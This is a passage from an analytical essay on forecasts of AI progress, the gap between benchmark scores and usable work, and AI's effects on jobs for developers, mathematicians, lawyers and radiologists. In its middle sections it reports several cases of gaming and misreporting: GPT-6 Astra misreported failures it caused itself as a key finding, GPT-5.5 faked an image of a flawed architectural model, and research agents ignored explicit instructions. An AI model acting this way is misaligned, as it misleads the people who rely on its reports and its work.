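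| Redwood Research, earlier in 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |

Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) gives his two main reasons: how well AI now does research in mathematics and computer science, and METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. He thinks the field could make ten years of progress in one if AI takes over more of the research. He also says his clearest mistake in past forecasts was expecting AI to move more slowly than it did.

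His number is a judgment. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says that nobody has a quantitative model or a set of comparable past events from which to derive the probability of an AI takeover.

Lifland and colleagues check their forecast with several simpler methods. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of AI's help gives mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker support for the forecast than it appears, because much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. If the company's staff overrate AI's help, or if its recent pace is largely due to one unusually large training run, several of the dates would move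 later together.

Before METR's report, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of full automation of research by the end of 2028 at almost double the author's earlier estimate of about 15%. It also predicted time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A forecaster can therefore expect astonishing results on some tasks and still think full automation unlikely within two years.

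In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons why progress might take longer. Models may be harder to improve at the top of the human range, where there is less training data. They may need real memory and continuous learning, which written notes can only partly replace. A shortage of computing power around 2028 could also slow progress more than expected. Alexander calls the effect of AI on its own development one of the biggest gaps in his thinking, and says it could go very fast or stall for lack of chips.

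Survey respondents also tend to expect slower progress. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2026), as summarised in Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, gave economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public three scenarios for AI up to 2030. Superforecasters favoured slower development, but AI experts and the public gave more weight to the rapid scenario. Even assuming rapid progress, only people in the AI industry expected economic growth above 4% a year. Superforecasters' poor record on AI is a reason to discount their view of the technology, but less so their view of growth, because cautious growth forecasts have been right so far.

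The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor, expects AI's effects to stay gradual unless something like recursive self-improvement intervenes. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he takes that possibility seriously but argues that no milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. His argument is about effects outside AI companies, so it is compatible with a forecast of automated AI research in 2027.

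The two sides differ most over whether AI that excels at work with checkable results can acquire the abilities it lacks. In December 2025 Patel thought it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build that ability. The mathematical results of 2026 weaken his argument, because models solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and did so without first learning as people do. Researchers can also partly check a new learning method by training a model with it and seeing whether the model improves. But each check may take weeks and many chips, far more than checking a proof by computer, so success in mathematics may carry over to learning methods only slowly.

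None of these forecasts is a direct prediction of whether the next 18 months will match the last 18. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, progress will probably be much faster than in the last 18 months, unless companies or governments hold it back. A median forecast of 2034 for AI that can do most knowledge work doesn't imply a slowdown, because models could improve as much by June 2028 as they did in the last 18 months and still fall short of that goal. A forecaster who predicts less improvement has to expect something to weaken the current pace, such as a shortage of chips, diminishing gains from reinforcement learning or a deliberate slowdown.

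Some of the boldest forecasts are for early 2027. Anthropic has forecast what it calls powerful AI, roughly AI that outperforms leading experts in most fields, by then. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this as a prediction that events could clearly prove wrong, and judged it unlikely to come true. The filtered model's median is February 2027. Missing both dates would be weak evidence about a match by June 2028, because the recent pace could continue without either milestone arriving that early.

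## How test scores translate into finished work

Forecasters who expected fast progress on tests have mostly been right, yet AI has had little visible effect on the economy. One likely reason is that a model can score well on a test and still not produce work an employer would accept.

### Why a good score may not mean finished work

Lee points out that most benchmarks, including METR's, use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. At work, tasks depend on other tasks and other people, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues can disagree about whether the result is good.

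A manager who asks for "the sales chart, updated for Thursday" may want last quarter's figures in the format the board likes, without a region the firm has just sold. A colleague knows this or knows whom to ask. Someone turning the request into a benchmark task would have to write all of this down, which would remove much of the difficulty.

Mistakes also compound. An agent that gets each step of a ten-step job right 95% of the time finishes the whole job correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If it also misunderstands one request in five, that falls to 48%.

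Catching mistakes helps a great deal. If the same agent noticed half of its errors and redid those steps, it would finish about 77% of the jobs it had understood. But it can only do this where errors show up quickly, as when a program crashes, and a badly chosen experiment may look fine for weeks.

Errors can spread even in mathematics, where checking is relatively easy. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October, a day after releasing them. A sign error had undermined one argument and the work that relied on it.

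### What OpenAI found among its own researchers

OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026, the share of real research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

OpenAI had described its basic method in September. An AI classifier goes through tasks that researchers gave to coding agents, and OpenAI groups them by how long a person would probably have taken. These lengths are estimates, whereas most of METR's come from timing people. OpenAI counts only tasks whose outcome it can determine, which probably makes the agents look better than they are, since work that is hard to judge is often hard to do.

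Success varied widely by type of work. The figures for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's findings.

| Kind of task at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
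| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, in broader categories, agents scored 69% on communication, 58% on analysis and 43% on building research infrastructure. Compounding errors may explain part of the difference. An agent watching a training run repeats much the same check, and a mistake in one check needn't affect the next, but the parts of a large program all have to work together.

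These differences also make the overall trend harder to interpret. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 35% of launches, and never improve. If researchers raise monitoring from a tenth of what they delegate to half, the overall success rate would still rise from 39% to 57%. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate could explain some of the improvement. Its September report had found especially notable growth in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work where agents do best. Some of the doubling since March may therefore come from researchers delegating more of the work that agents do well.

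In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because a person supervises the system, this result is not directly comparable with the 35% on tasks of less than a day. A person had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

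### Why people pay for agents that often fail

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of these agents a day in October at list prices. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) adds that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Such hypothetical trades are weak evidence, but the answers strongly favor the agents even though they fail at more than half of these tasks.

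A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a researcher hands over a task, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent failed. The average time saved is

pT − c

where p is the agent's success rate, T is the time the task takes by hand, and c is the time needed to brief the agent and check its work. For a three-hour task with half an hour of briefing and checking, the saving was about 11 minutes at March's success rate and 53 minutes at October's. Success doubled and the time saved rose more than fourfold.

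If checking took 90 minutes, delegating would still have lost time in October. Researchers complained to OpenAI that agents produced work that looked finished but contained mistakes that took a lot of correcting. They also thought agents had poor judgment about which ideas to pursue. When they named the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to people, though some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

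### Naam's case against the benchmark trends

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do at work. Using figures from OpenAI and Google, he estimates that agents have an 80% success rate on real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. He then infers benchmark horizons from each model's ECI score, using the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. These are 33 times as long as the real horizons at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

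In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had cited METR's time horizons and the ECI as evidence that very powerful AI is close.

The gap in level is real, but much of it comes from measuring different things. METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, and Naam acknowledges that METR thought a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. His benchmark horizons, about nine hours for OpenAI's model and six for Google's, are also projections. Others had reported shorter 80% horizons of about three hours in September, according to 80,000 Hours, and four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Naam's own chart. Those are 11 to 15 times as long as OpenAI's 16 minutes, a gap not much larger than the difference in expertise could explain. That difference would explain less of the gap for Google's nine minutes.

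Naam also claims that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew too slowly from June to October. That claim matters more for the next 18 months, because a constant gap would not slow progress. OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. The table shows the results of fitting METR's curve to those percentages, assuming the two groups of tasks take 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Horizon on OpenAI's real tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doublings |
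|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 1.4 |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.4 |

The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, a little slower than METR's benchmark trends of 4.3 and 3.6 months, while the horizon at 80% success barely grew. Both results come from the same four percentages. They differ because agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length.

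The 80% row is unreliable because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than the ones it was fitted to. The published percentages are also rounded, so the small rise could actually be a modest fall or more than a doubling. The 50% row is more reliable, though changes in delegation could have inflated it.

Real requests can also be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If 15% of tasks are like this, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Given the slope implied by 80,000 Hours' figures, this alone would cut the measured 80% horizon to less than a fifth of its length. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for such tasks and for faulty tools and finds that his conclusions change little, but the true share of such tasks is uncertain.

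Naam is probably right that agents' reliability at work has grown slowly, but results on real tasks don't support a general claim that models have improved far less on them than on benchmarks. Google's published figures cover only one period, so they can't show a trend.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

Epoch AI avoided the problem of self-selected tasks by choosing the tasks in advance. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on regular work such as designing graphics and planning research projects. There were 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored the work against a list of requirements they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% meant Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

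Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October, but Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. Models tend to meet the easy requirements first, so a score of 65% doesn't mean the task is two-thirds automated. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models.

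In November Hong tested newer models, and again none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two have roughly equal scores at the top of the ECI. If Epoch AI graded both rounds the same way, Anthropic's best model improved a great deal within weeks, while OpenAI's gained several points on the ECI but did no better on these tasks. Eleven tasks are too few to show that this happens generally.

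Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a reason to doubt that agents will catch their own mistakes, at least where quality is a matter of judgment.

When an Epoch AI researcher tried to automate his own job in February, the models failed every task. By October, Epoch AI had dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A gain of a few points that makes a model reliable enough to use can therefore be worth more to an employer than a much larger gain that leaves it unreliable.

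### Open-ended work and learning on the job

Agents show weaknesses on longer research projects that may not appear on short tasks. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which agents with budgets of thousands of dollars spent up to six days on the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors rejected both results.

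The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them based on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of the budget for running models unspent. Their own automated reviews identified many of the problems that the experts later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the agents also ignored explicit instructions on length and timing, which is a failure regardless of the reviewers' preferences. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that models also did worse on METR's tests of judgment than on checkable work.

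An employee who does badly in the first week usually improves. Epoch AI tested whether models also improve with experience by having them play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly. In July it reported little evidence that they do.

In another game, the strategy video game Slay the Spire, the best models went from struggling to win to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty within six months. That improvement came from one generation of models to the next. It suggests that developers can quickly raise performance on a given kind of task, but an employer whose work has unusual rules may have to wait for the next model or write the rules down. Notes and instructions can teach a model some of these rules, and companies will certainly try to teach more this way by June 2028.

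### Measuring whether developers work faster

Another approach is to leave people in charge and measure how AI changes the time they take. METR's early-2025 experiment, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down, was a randomised trial of this kind. METR randomly chose which tasks developers could use AI on, so the tasks with and without AI should have been about equally hard.

By early 2026, AI had gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the speedup from newer models is material, but that the trial can no longer measure its size. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk having to work without it.

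A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks where it helps. In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% overall. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks where AI helps, the trial would show a saving of only about 8%. Task times also become unreliable when people run several agents at once, because the same hour is spent on more than one task.

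The tr
ials' results changed from a slowdown to a speed-up during roughly the same period as the large benchmark gains of the last 18 months, which is some evidence that those gains carried over to real work. But without a reliable figure for the speed-up, these trials can't show whether the next gain is as large.

### Paid freelance and professional work

Freelance projects offer a stricter test because a client has already paid for an acceptable version. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) found in October 2025 that the best agent could complete only 2.5% of such projects. The benchmark has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video and data analysis, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a client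 would accept it.

Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The agents also had better software around them than the earlier ones, so the improvement didn't come from the models alone, although a client would benefit either way.

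The judges' work is hard to automate. AI judges gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high, partly because judging a design requires opening it in professional software, which agents do badly. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a flawed 3D model. These problems are a reason for caution about any success rate from an AI classifier, including OpenAI's, though checking whether code runs is usually easier than checking whether a building design is sound.

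In a test from the University of California, Berkeley, AI agents completed about one in four assignments from working professionals, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. The test's creators wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs during 2026 or 2027. The result makes that look very unlikely for 2026.

### Would a benchmark match bring a match in usable work?

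Because completion rates are still low, another equal gain in capability could raise them by more than the last one did. On the ECI's curve, equal gains in capability multiply the odds of success by the same factor. Fable 5's odds on the freelance projects were about seven times those of the best agent in October 2025. If another gain of the same size multiplied the odds by seven again, the completion rate would rise from 16% to about 58%, an increase of 42 percentage points compared with 13 for the previous gain. This assumes that freelance projects behave like an ordinary benchmark and that improvements in the surrounding software contribute as much as they did last time.

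The same method gives an implausible answer for OpenAI's tasks. If success rates kept growing at their March-to-October pace for another 18 months, agents would complete about 93% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 94% of four-to-eight-hour ones. Agents are unlikely to do better on the longer tasks, so the recent pace can't be a reliable guide. Part of the growth probably reflects which tasks researchers chose to delegate. At half the recent pace, measured in log-odds, agents would still complete about 77% of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

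If benchmark scores rose as much in the next 18 months as in the last 18, the number of checkable tasks that agents finish for someone who reviews the results would therefore probably rise by at least as much as it did before. Agents are less likely to improve as much at work that depends on judgment or on learning an employer's habits, and Epoch AI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that they might not improve at it for a while.

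The amount of work that people can safely leave unchecked will probably also grow by less. If a model succeeded 77% of the time, delegating a three-hour task and spending half an hour checking the result would save about 108 minutes, twice as much as in October. If checking took 90 minutes, the saving would be only 48 minutes. More than one in five results would still be wrong, so someone would have to keep checking them all.

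## What continued rapid progress would mean for professions

An agent that can do most of a job's tasks doesn't remove most of the job, because people still have to do the remaining tasks and check the agent's work. Cheaper work may also attract more customers, and employers may take years to reorganise.

### From tasks to working hours

Suppose AI takes over some of a profession's tasks while its output stays the same. The hours people still have to work, as a share of the old hours, are

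H = 1 − a(1 − c)

Here a is the share of working time that people used to spend on the tasks AI now does, and c is the time they need to check its work, as a share of the time those tasks used to take. If AI takes over 60% of the work (a = 0.6) and checking it takes a fifth as long as doing it did (c = 0.2), people spend 40% of the old hours on the remaining tasks and 12% on checking, or 52% in total. Customers would have to buy about 92% more of the work (1/0.52 ≈ 1.92) to keep total hours level.

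| Share of the job that AI does | Checking time, compared with doing the task | Hours needed for the same output | Rise in demand that keeps hours level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | a fifth | 52% | 92% |
| 60% | a tenth | 46% | 117% |
| 80% | a fifth | 36% | 178% |
| 80% | a tenth | 28% | 257% |
| 95% | a tenth | 14.5% | 590% |

These numbers are invented. In the last row, AI does nearly the whole job, and customers would have to buy almost seven times as much.

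An employer who considers only cost will check less as agents improve. If a mistake costs $10,000 and an agent makes one in every 50 pieces of work, a check that catches every mistake is worth $200 per piece. At one mistake in 500, it is worth $20. But law and professional rules can keep people checking anyway. A doctor or lawyer who signs a document is responsible for it and can lose their licence over it, even if a model wrote it. Employers in licensed professions may therefore keep spending heavily on checking long after agents become reliable.

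Demand is harder to predict. Crane and Soto (2026) explain in *AI and Coder Employment* that coding assistants could reduce the number of programmers if customers want only slightly more software at a lower price, or increase it if they want much more. They think growth is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products. If the price fell in proportion to the hours in the first row, to 52% of its old level, total hours would stay the same as long as customers kept spending the same total amount. But wages are only part of most prices. If they make up half and the rest doesn't change, the price falls by only 24%, and customers would have to respond far more strongly to buy the 92% more needed to keep total hours the same.

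The speed of adoption determines who bears the loss. If every employer reached the first row within 18 months and demand stayed flat, hours would fall by about 35% a year, and employers would have to dismiss people. If adoption took eight years, hours would fall by about 8% a year. With 10% of workers leaving each year anyway, employers could make that cut without dismissing anyone by filling only about one vacancy in five. The loss would then fall on people looking for their first job.

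### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used US payroll records from ADP for a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. It divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as much as in the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

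Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Their employment fell in occupations where people tend to have Claude do whole tasks, while employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers, in occupations where people tend to use Claude to help with their own work.

The gap has not grown faster as models have improved. It reached 15% in July 2025, after 32 months, and grew another four points in the next 11 months. That is about half a point a month at first and slightly less afterwards, although agents became far more capable in the second period. Employers may be slow to react, or much of the gap may have causes other than AI.

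Brynjolfsson and colleagues test other possible causes of the gap between the groups most and least exposed to AI. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, but it halves, from 18 percentage points to nine, when they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. This comparison hides part of AI's effect if graduate occupations are doing badly because AI is good at what degrees teach, but it removes a rival explanation if they are doing badly because the pandemic left graduates less well prepared.

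Government records support the direction of the result. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in the industries most exposed to AI fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed ones. Changes in monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. The timing also casts some doubt on AI as the cause, because hiring dropped immediately after the release, when the models could do little office work on their own and few employers had reorganised around them.

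IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports a Bank of Korea finding that South Korea lost 285,000 jobs among people aged 15 to 29 between June 2022 and June 2026, 94% of them in industries highly exposed to AI. Exposed industries added 173,000 jobs for people in their fifties. South Korea's shrinking young population explains some of the losses, but not why they were so concentrated in exposed industries. Goldman Sachs found that US call-centre employment was 39% below its earlier trend, one of the largest measured declines in any exposed line of work.

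### Why other studies find little effect

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines US unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when that year's graduates were entering the job market. If agents had made entry-level workers unnecessary, the effect should have first appeared that summer. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump compared with previous summers, or rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one didn't change the result.

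This can be true alongside a 19% gap. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a sales assistant is employed, so unemployment doesn't rise. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. The monthly survey that Fairlie and Wu used is also fairly small, so it could miss a moderate effect.

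The choice of firms also affects the result. ADP's clients in the study tend to be large, and more of their staff work in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 percentage points at these firms but only two points in a national census survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources gave similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differed most in education, health and public administration. The payroll figure therefore looks sound for office work in business but too large for the whole economy.

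Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a survey of 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official records of their earnings and hours. Employers encouraged about 43% of the workers to use chatbots and forbade only 6% to, and nearly one in five users saved more than an hour on the days they used one. But users' earnings and hours did not change relative to those of similar non-users, and the researchers could rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2%. Entry-level jobs had declined in exposed occupations in Denmark as well, but firms that adopted AI were not driving the decline.

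That last finding is the best evidence against blaming AI for the loss of entry-level jobs, but it has two weaknesses. The Danish records end in December 2024, before agents were very useful, and a firm can hire less because it expects AI to do the work soon. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

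Other economists mainly blame a slow job market. EPI's *Class of 2026* names low overall hiring as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. When employers hire and dismiss few people, new entrants do badly with or without AI. In a study summarised by Higher Ed Dive, William Rodgers and Alice Kassens tie about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18-to-24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills, and describe AI's role as narrow and early.

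Together, the studies make it likely that employers have cut entry-level hiring in office jobs exposed to AI and that AI caused some of the cuts, though nobody has shown how much. The effect is clearer in freelance markets because clients can stop ordering work immediately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which writers' monthly earnings on one platform fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

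### Software developers

Developers have the most capable agents of any profession and few rules about using them. Even so, US employment in jobs that involve a lot of programming was still growing when Crane and Soto measured it. After they adjusted for slow growth in the industries that employ programmers, it was growing about three percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for, and use this division to explain why jobs have lasted. Agents have taken over much of the building. In a study of 100,000 developers that they cite, agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases of finished software. In another dataset, developers kept only 44% of the code agents produced.

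The two figures from the larger study allow a rough estimate of how much of the work was writing code. If writing code became eight times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% rise in output implies that it had been about 26% of the work. Making it instant would then raise output by only another five percent or so, to 36% above the old level. Treating eight times the code as eight times the speed overstates the agents' speedup, because some of the extra code is padding. But the estimate supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that better code-writing alone will change little from here.

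A second gain as large as the last would matter more if it reached planning, testing and maintenance, which take up the other 74% of developers' time. If agents also halved that time, a team could release about 2.7 times as much as before agents. This projection depends on judgment and reliability, where agents have lagged. There are early signs of such gains, at least for small projects. thezvi mentions one person who spent 70 hours of screen time over two months building software that Claude estimated would once have taken 7,000 hours. This is weak evidence because Claude was estimating its own usefulness, and software for one person also needs far less checking than software for a bank.

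Layoff announcements are a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor looked into several layoffs that companies had attributed to AI and found financial trouble or pressure from investors behind them. New York asks companies that file notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. By late May 2026, only one had said yes, for 46 of roughly 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to report automation to the state, but in one survey 59% of US hiring managers said they play up AI when they explain cuts.

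### Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists

In 2026, AI changed the daily work of mathematicians more than that of almost any other profession. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers with results from an internal model. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and a more general version of it. In theoretical computer science, Anthropic proved that VP and VNP are different, which settles an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question.

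Finding a proof used to be the hard part, and checking it could take months. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes how Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), the people who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof within a day, and McBurnett himself ran checks on all of OpenAI's Lean proofs without understanding any of them. For work like this, c in the formula is close to zero. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Papers without a formal proof still need ordinary referees, and OpenAI has had to withdraw some of the ones it released.

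Mathematicians can have a correct proof of a theorem and still not understand why it is true. The first version of the Riemann proof would fill about 250,000 pages, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that nobody yet knew why the theorem was true. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, or about 1,100 pages at the same number of lines per page, which a group of specialists could read. In a lecture that summer, Terence Tao had already urged mathematicians to value being first less and "proof digestion" more, by which he meant explaining, refereeing and finding the right proof of a result.

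Choosing problems has become more important for the same reason. A model can produce endless variations on a theorem, most of them uninteresting. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that the judgment to tell which results matter will become the scarce skill. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI scanner build an image from far fewer measurements. Someone first had to suspect that this was possible, and the mathematician who wrote the article doubts that today's models would have asked whether it was.

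It isn't settled who gets credit when AI solves a mathematical problem. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, wrote its rules before AI could do this and hasn't decided whether to pay. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, but the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says it took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Eugenia Cheng says the Riemann proof is no more mathematics than flying a helicopter to the top of Everest is mountaineering.

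No study has yet measured an effect on mathematicians' jobs. Most mathematicians work at universities, which pay them to teach as well as to prove theorems, so a large supply of cheap proofs from models wouldn't directly reduce the number of posts. Hannah Fry worries that governments may ask why they should fund a department to do what a model does faster and more cheaply.

If models improved as much again by June 2028, they would probably also take over much of the work of digesting proofs, such as shortening and explaining them, which they are already getting better at. Models choosing which problems to work on would be a larger change, but a less certain one, because nobody can check automatically whether a question was worth asking. In fields close to physics or engineering, people might then spend most of their time saying what they need and deciding which of many correct answers to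 use.

### Lawyers

There is little evidence on lawyers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list them among the jobs that people can do remotely but that have relatively low exposure to AI, because so much of the work involves dealing with people. Their results for young workers are therefore weak evidence about newly qualified lawyers. Danish workers did mention checking text for legal accuracy as a new task that chatbots had created, so AI can add legal work as well as remove it.

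When a model does legal research, a lawyer can look up each case it cites and confirm within minutes that the case exists and that the model described it accurately. Finding out whether the model missed an important case is harder, because the lawyer has to redo much of the search. A more reliable model would miss fewer cases, but the lawyer couldn't tell that from a single memo. Firms would need a record of how the model did on hundreds of old matters before they could safely stop repeating its searches.

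Professional rules also slow the adoption of AI. Most US states let only licensed lawyers give legal advice for a fee, and generally bar nonlawyers from owning law firms, so a technology company can't simply sell a model as a lawyer. Hourly billing weakens law firms' own incentive to use AI. The American Bar Association said in 2024 that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the hours they actually work, so a firm that uses AI to halve the time on a contract also halves its fee unless it changes how it charges.

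Cheaper drafting may also increase demand for legal work without benefiting clients, because much of that work is adversarial. If drafting falls to half the price and both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, their clients pay as much as before and neither side gains an advantage. But lower prices could bring in many new clients who currently go without advice on problems such as a tenancy or a small debt.

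Another gain of the same size would probably change document review and routine contract work first, because law firms can test a model on past work and already give these tasks to junior staff. Firms would then need fewer trainees for the same caseload. Advocacy and negotiation would change much less. These are projections, and no payroll data supports them yet.

### Doctors who read medical images

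In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and the best trial so far tested AI as a partner for them rather than a replacement.

In the Swedish trial, researchers randomly divided about 106,000 women who came for breast cancer screening in 2021 and 2022 into two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores, two read those with the highest, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

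Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. With AI, radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers at screening (338 of 420), compared with 73.8% without it (262 of 355). They raised no more false alarms with AI than without it. Doctors diagnosed 82 cancers between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a 12% difference that could be due to chance. The researchers mainly wanted to show that AI did no worse on this measure, and they did. In the interim results, AI had cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

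How much the higher detection rate helps patients is partly unclear. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings in their group. Some of the other 65 would have appeared after the two years of follow-up, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, and the women diagnosed with them were treated needlessly. The reduction in work is clearer, though reading screening images is only part of the job. If reading takes 40% of a breast radiologist's hours, cutting it by 44% frees about 18% of their total hours.

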